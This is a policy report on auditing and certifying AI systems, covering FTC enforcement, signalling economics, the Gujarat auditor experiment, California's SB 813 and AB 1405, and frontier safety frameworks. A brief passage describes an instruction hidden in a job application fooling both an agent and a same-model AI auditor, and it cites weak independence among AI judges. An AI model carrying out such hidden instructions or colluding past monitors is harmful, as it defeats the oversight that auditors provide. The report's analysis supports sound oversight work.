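A company doesn't break the law just by ignoring a voluntary framework, but it may if it falsely claims to follow one. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. The company must also have a reasonable basis for factual claims about its product when it makes them.

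In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its software had no gender or racial bias. The company agreed to an order that bars it from making such claims without reliable tests to support them. An order like this is a common outcome for a first deceptive claim, and the company may be fined if it breaks the order.

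The vaguer a claim is, the harder it is to prove false. A company that has done very little could truthfully say it is "aligned with the NIST AI RMF". But the claim "We test every release for bias, and no release has had a ratio below 0.80" is false if one release had a ratio of 0.71. Companies that make specific claims therefore face the most liability, even though buyers need specific claims. A buyer can correct this by putting the specific statement in the contract.

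If the software company promises in its contract to test every release and then skips four, the shop chain can claim breach of contract. It doesn't need to show that the public was misled, though it usually has to prove a loss to recover much money. The chain could make this easier by agreeing in advance on a remedy, such as a refund or the right to end the contract. Companies often use contracts to shift liability to a business partner, but Colorado's new law doesn't let them do this for their own violations of state discrimination law, although they can still buy insurance.

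A company can lose its insurance cover if it gives the insurer a false answer. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, over a cyber insurance application that said the company used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that the company had used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An AI company runs the same risk if it falsely tells its insurer that it tests every release for bias.

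Investors can also sue over false statements that matter to the value of their shares, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring its own cases. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the SEC a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. The rule is stricter for a company selling shares to the public, because investors can generally recover losses from it over a materially false claim in its registration statement without proving that it intended to deceive them. Courts often dismiss legal claims based on vague praise such as "responsible AI", so here too a specific statement carries more risk.

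### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

In the summer of 2026 the FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. The investigation became public on 30 September, one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Two weeks later an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for information about potential consumer protection violations (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

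The FTC's demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

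The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic does not mean that it has accused either company of wrongdoing. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) pointed out that early press reports described no specific conduct under investigation. None of the coverage describes an allegation that either company lied about following the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or any other framework. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, so it could be investigating harm that doesn't involve a false statement.

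Still, the FTC could use the listed documents to test a safety claim by comparing what a company told customers in its marketing materials with what its records of safeguards and incidents show it knew at the time. The agency may also look beyond the companies' own files. Bot Mutiny cites a report that it planned to request information from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

Answering such demands is expensive even for a company that has done nothing wrong. Curi reports that Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors on the day the FTC demanded its executives' testimony, and that it warned the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. A company with dated test reports for each version can at least find what the agency asks for. But if its advertising promised more than those reports support, they will also help the agency prove it.

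## When does an auditor's approval tell the reader anything?

An FTC investigation may discourage false claims, but it doesn't help a shop chain that has to choose a ranking tool this month, so the chain may rely on an auditor's approval instead. That approval is useful only if a company with a bad tool would have trouble getting it.

### Which companies buy the certificate

Suppose a certificate brings any company that sells ranking tools $200,000 in extra profit, before the cost of getting certified. A sound company already tests its releases and keeps records, so certification costs it $120,000. An unsound company would have to spend $300,000, because it would need to build a testing programme or fake one well enough to fool the auditors. The sound company gains $80,000 by getting certified, while the unsound one would lose $100,000. Only the sound company therefore gets certified, and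 a buyer can use the certificate to tell the two apart without inspecting either.

Economists call this signalling. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, developed the idea for education. Employers can't see directly how able an applicant is, but more able people may find it easier to stay in education. The signal is credible, as Georgiadis explains in *Module 16*, a set of university lecture notes, because only they are willing to get the extra years. For the certificate, the condition is:

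cost to a sound company < value of the certificate < cost to an unsound company

Now suppose the auditors become lax. They accept a template policy and stop opening release files, and the unsound company's cost falls to $150,000. It now gains $50,000 by getting certified, so both companies do. Both pay over $100,000, and the chain can't use the certificate to tell them apart. The sound company can't easily drop out, because buyers might assume that a company without a certificate is worse than the rest.

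The signal can also fail when the certificate becomes more valuable. If a government made it a condition of a contract worth $350,000 in profit, the unsound company would want it even at a cost of $300,000. The company would become sound if it spent that money on real testing, but it may spend it on better fakes instead. Governments and insurers that attach larger rewards to a certificate therefore also need stricter auditors.

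### How much a pass should change a buyer's mind

Real auditors sometimes approve unsound companies and reject sound ones. In a hypothetical example, 200 companies, half of them sound, all go to a lax auditor and then to a strict one.

| | Lax auditor | Strict auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Sound companies that pass | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Unsound companies that pass | 70 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Chance that a company with a pass is sound | 95 ÷ 165 ≈ 58% | 90 ÷ 105 ≈ 86% |
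| Chance that a company that failed is unsound | 30 ÷ 35 ≈ 86% | 85 ÷ 95 ≈ 89% |

Before any audit, the chain would put the chance that a company is sound at 50%. A pass from the lax auditor raises that to only about 58%, while a pass from the strict one raises it to about 86%. The strict auditor also harms more sound companies, failing 10 of them compared with the lax auditor's 5.

A failed audit is strong evidence that a company is unsound, even from the lax auditor, but companies rarely advertise their failures and can try again elsewhere. If an unsound company can approach three strict auditors in turn, and their mistakes are independent, its chance of getting at least one pass rises from 15% to about 39%. Nearly every sound company also passes within three attempts, so the chance that a company with a pass is sound falls from 86% to about 72%, even though none of the auditors has become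 less honest. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes the same effect in research on credit ratings, where shopping around and selective disclosure can bias the published ratings even if each agency's own estimates are unbiased.

The chance that an approved company is sound also depends on the share of companies that are sound to begin with. If only one in five is, a pass from the strict auditor raises the chance to just 60%.

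Buyers don't know how often an auditor passes sound companies or how often unsound ones pass. The overall failure rate is little help, because an auditor who fails almost nobody may be lax, or may be so strict that unsound companies don't apply. Rechecking a sample of the auditor's work can help show which is true.

### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit, and many choose and pay a private auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different arrangement.

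The old system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees. The researchers inferred that auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

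The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for the new system and left the rest in the old one. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit
- staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks
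- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000

The researchers also had the colleges recheck some plants under the old system. The auditors had falsely reported compliance in about 29% of the readings there. For airborne particles, they reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the rechecks found 59%. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

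The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

The probability example can be repeated with the study's figures. Under the old system, about 56% of readings were truly within the limit, but auditors reported about 84% as within it. Even if they never reported a compliant reading as over the limit, their reports of compliance were right at most 66% of the time. Under the new system, the true share was about 62% and the reported share about 67%, so a report of compliance could be right up to 92% of the time.

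Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit. A plant slightly above the limit therefore had less to fear from an honest report.

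Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise it. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the staff doing the rechecks might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer.

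### What carries over to AI

Software audits have the same conflict of interest, because a software company normally chooses and pays both the firm that certifies it to ISO/IEC 42001 and the accountant who writes its SOC 2 report. Accreditation bodies check auditors' qualifications, but Gujarat's experience suggests that qualifications may not be enough. The firms that worked under both systems there had the skill to measure pollution correctly, but did so more often when they had an incentive to.

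The rechecks are harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet by the same method. A recheck would also work for the ranking tool's selection ratio, because a second tester who runs the same version on the same applications should get the same number. But it would not work for judging whether the company's impact assessment is adequate, because two honest auditors could disagree. A bonus for agreeing with the recheck might then teach auditors to guess what the second team expects.

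Voluntary frameworks also lack the regulator's power to punish. About one in ten of the plants that filed audits during the study had lost a utility connection at least once in the year before it. Without such penalties, a more honest audit would change a company's behaviour only if customers, insurers or investors reacted to a bad report.

Companies with bad tools can also skip a voluntary audit. Even in Gujarat, where the audits were compulsory, around 30% of plants in the study filed no report in a given year, and the data suggest that especially dirty plants were among them. Buyers often aren't suspicious of a company that has no audit to show, though in theory they should be. Dranove and Jin report that many makers of high-fat salad dressings left the fat content off the label until a US law required it, and that the fattiest dressings lost significant sales once the label listed it.

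Random assignment would need some adjustment. An auditor may take weeks to understand how a company builds and releases its software, and would waste much of that effort if somebody else took over the next year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when learning about a client takes a lot of work.

### What makes an auditor credible

Independence prevents the auditor from softening a finding to keep the client. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning about $25 million from it for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so an unwelcome audit could have cost the firm both. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit firms keep auditing and consulting strictly separate, that lead auditors own no shares in the client, and that staff wait before moving from one side to the other. They also want audit firms to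 avoid depending on a single client. Other fields often treat it as a warning sign when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, but that threshold may be too low for auditors of the most advanced AI because they have so few possible clients.

Disclosing a conflict of interest is a weaker remedy than removing it. Dranove and Jin cite research in which people did not sufficiently discount advice from a source they knew to be biased. Advisers who had disclosed a conflict could also feel freer to exaggerate.

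AI adds a technical form of dependence. If an auditor uses a language model to check an agent built on the same model, an instruction hidden in a job application could fool both. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite an earlier finding that a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families was worth only about two independent votes. They propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how much technology the two sides share, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit would therefore get 0 if the auditor used the client's own model and relied on the agent's account of itself, even if a regulator had appointed the auditor. Using the lowest grade is a sensible way to stop a strength in one area from hiding a weakness in another, but the paper supports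 the method with calculations from assumed values, not with results from real audits.

An independent auditor can still approve a worthless test if they lack the relevant expertise. An auditor who knew nothing about hiring, for example, might accept the careless competitor's test on invented applications because the report looked thorough. Few audit firms have experts in every subject an AI audit might cover. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists where necessary and take responsibility for the whole audit, including the specialists' work.

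Without enough access, the auditor can judge only what the client decides to show. Even full access may not be enough if the client can rewrite its records first. In an ordinary log, for example, an employee could backdate a threshold written after the test. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore rank evidence by who could have tampered with it. If the company regularly deposits a digital fingerprint of its log with an outside party, an auditor can detect later changes but can't tell from the fingerprint whether an entry was true when it was written.

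An auditor also needs the freedom to choose methods and publish results. Otherwise, the client can pick an easy test, or withhold a bad report and hire another auditor, as in the example with three auditors. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures and follow up problems they find. They also recommend writing down the questions and criteria beforehand, to keep auditors from adjusting the pass mark to fit the result. The client should be able to correct factual errors in a draft and have trade secrets removed from the public version, but its objections should be on record so that it can't quietly rewrite the conclusion.

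A stated scope keeps readers from assuming that the auditor examined everything. But an audit with too small a scope may have little effect. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, writes in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that New York City's law on audits of hiring tools seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour meaningfully. The report should also list what the auditor left out and why. A statement such as "We did not test for age discrimination because the company holds no data on age" is useful to the shop chain, which may have the data itself.

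Finally, an expiry date prevents a buyer from relying on an approval of software that has since changed. Brundage and colleagues would also downgrade an approval automatically when the conditions behind it no longer hold, such as when the company replaces the model. The field has not yet agreed on how large a change should trigger a downgrade.

### Who should pay the auditor?

Several of these conditions are hard to meet when the client hires the auditor. Brundage and colleagues list alternatives but don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They want to see progress towards a replacement by the end of 2026.

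| Who pays | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The client | Simple, and the company that benefits bears the cost | The auditor goes easy on the client to win the next contract |
| A pool of fees from the whole industry | The auditor's income doesn't depend on pleasing one company | The industry may influence whoever runs the pool |
| An insurer | The insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk it covers | Harms outside the policy get little attention |
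| The state | No company can withhold the fee | Low salaries, political pressure and too few experts |

Defenders of client payment argue that auditors have a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues found some support for this even in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets*, a theoretical paper, shows that a certifier can also lose money by becoming more accurate, because greater accuracy attracts good companies but sometimes drives away bad ones, which also pay fees. In its model, competition helps if each company uses one certifier, but can make the problem worse if companies collect several certificates.

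Credit ratings provide some evidence on who should pay. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake, as one would expect if fees influenced its ratings. Customers could pay for AI audits too, but each shop chain would rather wait for another chain to buy the report and then copy its choice.

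A pool comes closest to the Gujarat design, provided that companies don't choose their own auditors. If they did, auditors would still compete to be lenient, even though the pool paid them. The pool also has to pay auditors more than their costs, because an auditor who barely breaks even has little to lose by being struck off. *Intermediaries Revisited*, a paper on certification markets, warns that regulators can remove the profits that give certifiers a reason to invest in accuracy. Rechecks need not add much to the cost. If each one costs $10,000 and the pool rechecks one audit in five, they add an average of $2,000 per company.

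Unlike most outsiders, insurers can ask to examine a company's internal workings before covering it. According to *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), a theoretical paper on certifying that firms have kept their human skills as AI improves, customers can learn some of what an insurer finds from insurance terms in tender documents and ratings that brokers publish. The shop chain might therefore learn something about the ranking company from its insurance cover without reading the audit. But an insurer that finds a problem can protect itself by excluding that problem from the policy, which doesn't help the job applicants.

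State payment removes the commercial pressure but doesn't guarantee that the state does the checking. Brundage and colleagues recount that the US aviation regulator delegated so much work to Boeing that the company itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but 39% of them reported undue pressure from management in internal surveys. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

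For ordinary products such as the ranking tool, a pool with assigned auditors and random rechecks has the best evidence, though that evidence comes from one experiment in another field. Such a pool would be hard to start voluntarily, because the companies with the worst tools have the least reason to join. A large buyer could give them a reason by accepting only audits from the pool. Until a pool exists, the shop chain could pay a second tester to repeat the selection-rate test on the version it plans to buy, and make the software company's cooperation a condition of the sale.

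## Who checks the auditors?

The shop chain could hire its second tester from a large accounting firm or from a new company with no track record. Only a licensed accountant can sign a SOC 2 report, but in most places anyone may sell an "AI audit". *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) calls AI assurance an emerging field.

The accord that technology leaders signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 calls on developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore keep the commitment either by giving specialists months of access or by asking the firm that designed its safeguards to look over a few of them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited audits and would probably gain customers from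 stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

### Accreditation, registers and public oversight

Private accreditation bodies such as ANAB already check the firms that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. But accreditation is voluntary, so a firm without it can still sell audits to buyers who don't know to ask about accreditation.

A state can close that gap by requiring auditors to register or hold a licence. A register might record only who is in business, whereas a licence usually requires proof of competence, as it does for doctors. Under either system, the state might never look at an auditor's finished work.

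After Enron and other accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee auditors. An accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it audits a company whose shares trade on US markets. The board sets auditing standards and can fine or bar a firm that breaks them. Its inspectors review the files of selected audits, every year at firms with more than 100 such clients and at least every three years at the others. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the conflict of interest remains, but an inspector may notice if an auditor goes easy on a client.

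| | Private accreditation | State register | Public overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ANAB, for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers | California's register, from 2029 | The PCAOB, for auditors of listed companies |
| Can an unapproved firm sell audits? | Yes | Not the kind the law covers | No |
| When does somebody check the auditor? | Before accreditation and regularly afterwards | Mainly after a complaint | At regular inspections |
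| Who pays for the checking? | The certifiers | The auditors, through fees | Mostly the listed companies, through fees |

Firms that test the most capable models have started to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers evaluators who work inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Under its conditions, a developer should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment that depends on its findings. The evaluator should keep full editorial control and be open about its methods and access.

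Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the forum's longer set of independence rules, AEF-1, has serious loopholes. The check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In Bak-Coleman's invented example, a developer offers an evaluator a job at four times his current salary while he is still evaluating the developer. The evaluator worries that a critical report would lose him both the job and the next invitation to evaluate. The example shows what a good rule would have to prevent, though it isn't evidence that any real evaluator has softened a report. The hope of future access is especially hard to regulate, because an evaluator can have it without any payment or written agreement.

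### California's two laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, as reported in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a status called independent verification organisation (IVO) for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a register for auditors who check the controls that organisations need to comply with state law.

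The Government Operations Agency, part of the state's executive branch, will select and supervise IVOs. The enacted text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the designation criteria and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported that the state must certify IVOs by January 2028, but that deadline applies only to writing the rules, so the first designation could come later.

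An applicant has to submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and documents that let the agency check its claims. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether the applicant:

- can assess an AI system's risks and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment
- has enough technical expertise
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- is free from the control of the companies it assesses, and does not depend on them for its operations or management

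An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from a company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. It will sometimes be hard to decide what counts as payment. For example, Stan reports that METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack on the company Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's own agents. A regulator could treat such credits as payment or as access to the evidence. If the credits didn't depend on the findings, the ban on result-based payment would not cover them, though a regulator could still ask whether an investigator can do the work without them.

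Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, material misrepresentations, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. Starting at least a year after designation, each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its governance or funding. It may redact trade secrets, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

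SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO. AB 1405 is stricter on auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must be registered from 1 January 2029.

The definition of a covered audit is narrow and includes only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs for its AI to comply with state law. A certifier that checks a company against ISO/IEC 42001 uses an international standard, and the shop chain's tester counts who gets an interview, so it isn't clear that either would have to register.

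To register under AB 1405, an auditor gives the agency its contact details, the state laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. Auditors don't have to pass an exam or hold any particular accreditation, so registration is closer to a listing than a licence. But each audit team must have the necessary skills among its members, and the agency can add professional standards later.

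A registered auditor may not audit its own work, such as a control it designed for the client. It may not audit a client if another interest or relationship is likely to impair its independence. It may not assign anyone to the audit who, as the client's employee in the previous 12 months, had an important role in what is being audited. Individual auditors may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while working on the audit.

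An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months after the audit before taking such a job, but the enacted version lets them accept one the next day. In Bak-Coleman's example, discussing the job offer during a covered audit would be illegal, but an evaluator who expects an offer afterwards has the same reason to be lenient. Federal law is stricter about listed companies. An accounting firm can't audit a listed company if the company's chief financial officer worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year.

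AB 1405's rules on audit reports should help careful readers. A report has to give the audit's scope, its results and their basis, any deficiencies with suitable remedies, and any limitations, including gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. But the auditor gives the report to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

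Misconduct is hard to discover because the agency can investigate only after it receives a complaint. A company that has received an undeservedly good report has no reason to complain, and outsiders may never see the report. The most likely source of a complaint is an employee of the audit firm, and AB 1405 protects employees who report misconduct. The agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. It can also refer the case to the attorney general.

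Licensed accountants, unlike other auditors, satisfy the rules on reports and independence if they follow their profession's own standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates alleged violations. It makes sense not to create a second system of discipline when the profession already has one, but the board will need people who can judge the quality of AI tests.

### The legal benefit that SB 813 lost

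Verification under SB 813 brings only a modest legal benefit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive. The benefit depends on the standard rather than the auditor's status, so a company might also get it from an audit by a firm that isn't an IVO.

An early version of SB 813 offered developers much more protection. According to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. In lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified product had used reasonable care. If a certified triage tool missed a heart attack, the patient would have had to overcome that presumption. Under the enacted law, the developer can present the audit as evidence, and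 the court can decide how much it proves. The enacted law therefore gives developers no safe harbour, and a lax audit helps them less than it would have under the early version.

The legislature also dropped a plan for a more ambitious public body. The version of the bill before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing on 1 July (*SB 813*, 2026) would have created a seven-member commission to write a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard to identify systems substantially better than the law required. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise to judge standards for health care, banking, transport and every other field.

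Amendments made on 24 August removed the commission and both kinds of standards, according to BSA, a software industry group. The agency no longer has to write standards for AI systems, but it must still identify and consider existing standards and set up working groups. Without an advanced standard, a company has no official way to show that its product is better than the law requires. A developer can hire an IVO and publish the results, but buyers will have to check what the IVO tested.

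### Illinois, Virginia and Congress

California's two laws regulate auditors but don't require any developer to have an audit. The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the version the Illinois legislature passed covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

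The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, and has a right to the materials reasonably needed for this check. The lead auditor signs the report, which must explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, describe the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. State officials can get the full report, and the developer publishes a high-level summary.

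Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase has a fairly settled meaning in accounting but a much less settled one in frontier model testing, so two auditors could reasonably disagree about what it requires. California's criteria for IVOs may help Illinois developers choose an auditor, even though the Illinois act doesn't depend on them.

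Virginia has started with a study under HB 797, which directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend legislation for licensing AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group, expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. In a letter opposing SB 813, the trade association TechNet mentioned a pilot programme in Connecticut's SB 5 and an IVO proposal in Ohio's HB 628, and argued that developers working in several states could face incompatible sets of "best practices".

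In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft under which a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organisations (IVOs). Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records. The centre would receive the results, refer possible violations to the attorney general and suspend or revoke licences. Of the US proposals, this one would be closest to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), although receiving audit results is not the same as inspecting the auditors' files.

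### A clearinghouse that assigns the audits

None of these laws stops a company from choosing its own auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would assign an auditor to each audit instead. Audit firms would have to meet minimum benchmarks to be accredited, and developers who opted in would pay fees to finance the accredited auditors. The government would oversee the audit firms directly. The memo also recommends a stable source of funding for new firms, since the clearinghouse would have little choice of whom to assign if the market had only two or three auditors.

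The Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported pollution far more honestly, used both neutral assignment and shared funding. The proposal therefore has better support than most ideas for AI audits. Its four main recommendations do not mention Gujarat's random rechecks, but government oversight could include them.

The opt-in fee is a weakness because each developer that leaves raises the fee for the rest. If ten developers split costs of $20 million a year, each pays $2 million. If four leave, the other six each pay about $3.3 million, which gives them a reason to leave too. Developers who expect bad audits have the most reason to leave first. Congress could prevent this by making the fee compulsory or by requiring clearinghouse audits for federal contracts. Some developers may also join willingly. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic has suggested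 exploring licences for evaluators, along with government or pooled funding.

Political pressure could also be a problem. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so they want agencies to oversee private bodies rather than do all the technical work themselves. But the clearinghouse would be federal too, and if an administration could influence who runs it, it might also influence which auditor examines a favoured company.

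### Is it too early to approve auditors?

BSA welcomed the August amendments to SB 813 but still called a state framework for IVOs premature. Business groups had made a similar complaint about AB 1405, describing the AI auditing ecosystem as "virtually non-existent". *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, had already reported that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind the pace of AI innovation.

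Supporters reply that the shortage is a reason to start. Few people will train for a profession without clear entry requirements or reliable customers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July that several California bills had included AI audit requirements but that none had become law with the requirement intact. The committee interpreted the business groups' letter to mean that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may audit and how. SB 813 and AB 1405 supply some of those rules, so opponents of future audit requirements will have a weaker argument.

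Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* adds that every recognised assurance profession developed over time through hard experience. Fathom sponsored SB 813, but its point also supports some caution about the bill, because the agency has to write its criteria by 2028 with little experience to draw on. Fathom also quotes an expert who says that the same product may need a very different evaluation if its users are under 18. An agency that approves an IVO for "AI" in general could therefore approve it for work the IVO can't do. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out Britain's plan for developing the market.

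Industry influence is another concern. SB 813 guarantees places in its working groups to engineers from competing AI companies and to AI safety experts. The engineers know how the systems work, but they may favour tests that their own products pass. Under SB 813, the agency should consult consumer protection, labour and civil society organisations "as appropriate", so people who represent job applicants may not be included. However, the agency has to publish its criteria, so excluded groups can see and criticise them.

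The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) lists eight factors that third-party assessment needs to be effective. It warns that in a badly designed scheme, assessors may miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. All three failures could happen with the ranking tool. An auditor might confirm that the company ran its bias test on schedule without noticing that the test ignored applicants with disabilities or that the chain used a stricter cut-off. If a rejected applicant then sued, the company could still cite the audit in its defence.

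The cost would weigh more heavily on small developers. A $100,000 audit is 0.02% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million, but 10% for a start-up with $1 million. Desai warns that assurance too expensive for smaller firms will leave gaps across the market. The Illinois threshold exempts small developers. Under SB 813, participation is voluntary and the agency must accept existing audits where practicable. But customers could still require an IVO's assessment before buying, which would force a small company to pay for one or lose the sale.

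Small audit firms may struggle too. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' analysis of *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If registration fees had to cover all of that and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford the fee, but a specialist firm with three employees might decide not to register. The enacted law caps fees at the scheme's reasonable costs and doesn't prevent the legislature from paying part of those costs.

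The most serious objection is that early standards could make weak methods official. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Once a state accepts a method, auditors will train in it and companies will design their products to pass it. Supporting the July version of SB 813, the Alliance for Secure AI replied that a standing commission could update its standards faster than the legislature could amend a statute. The commission has since been dropped, but the agency must still review its criteria regularly, and each IVO proposes its own methods instead of following a single state test.

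Flexible methods don't fully remove the risk. A biased ranking tool can still pass the four-fifths test by luck if the sample is small. If the agency accepted that test as it stands, a company could keep drawing new samples until the tool passed, then show a court the successful audit. The agency could reduce this risk by having IVOs report every test they ran and its sample size. It would also need inspectors to open some of the files, because an auditor who helped a client hide earlier failures is unlikely to list them.

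## How are the developers of the most capable models audited?

The Illinois audit law covers only the handful of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies had safety frameworks before any state required one, and outsiders have mostly examined them on terms the companies agreed to. The potential harms are also larger than those of a ranking tool. A model could help somebody make a biological weapon, or an agent could break into another company's computers.

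### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer names the dangerous capabilities it will test for, sets a threshold for each, and describes the safeguards it will add if a model reaches that threshold.

A capability threshold concerns what a model could do if somebody misused it or it acted on its own, so a model can cross one before anybody comes to harm. When that happens, the developer normally continues the project but adds safeguards, such as filters that block answers about pathogens or tighter security against theft of the model, and then decides whether they are good enough.

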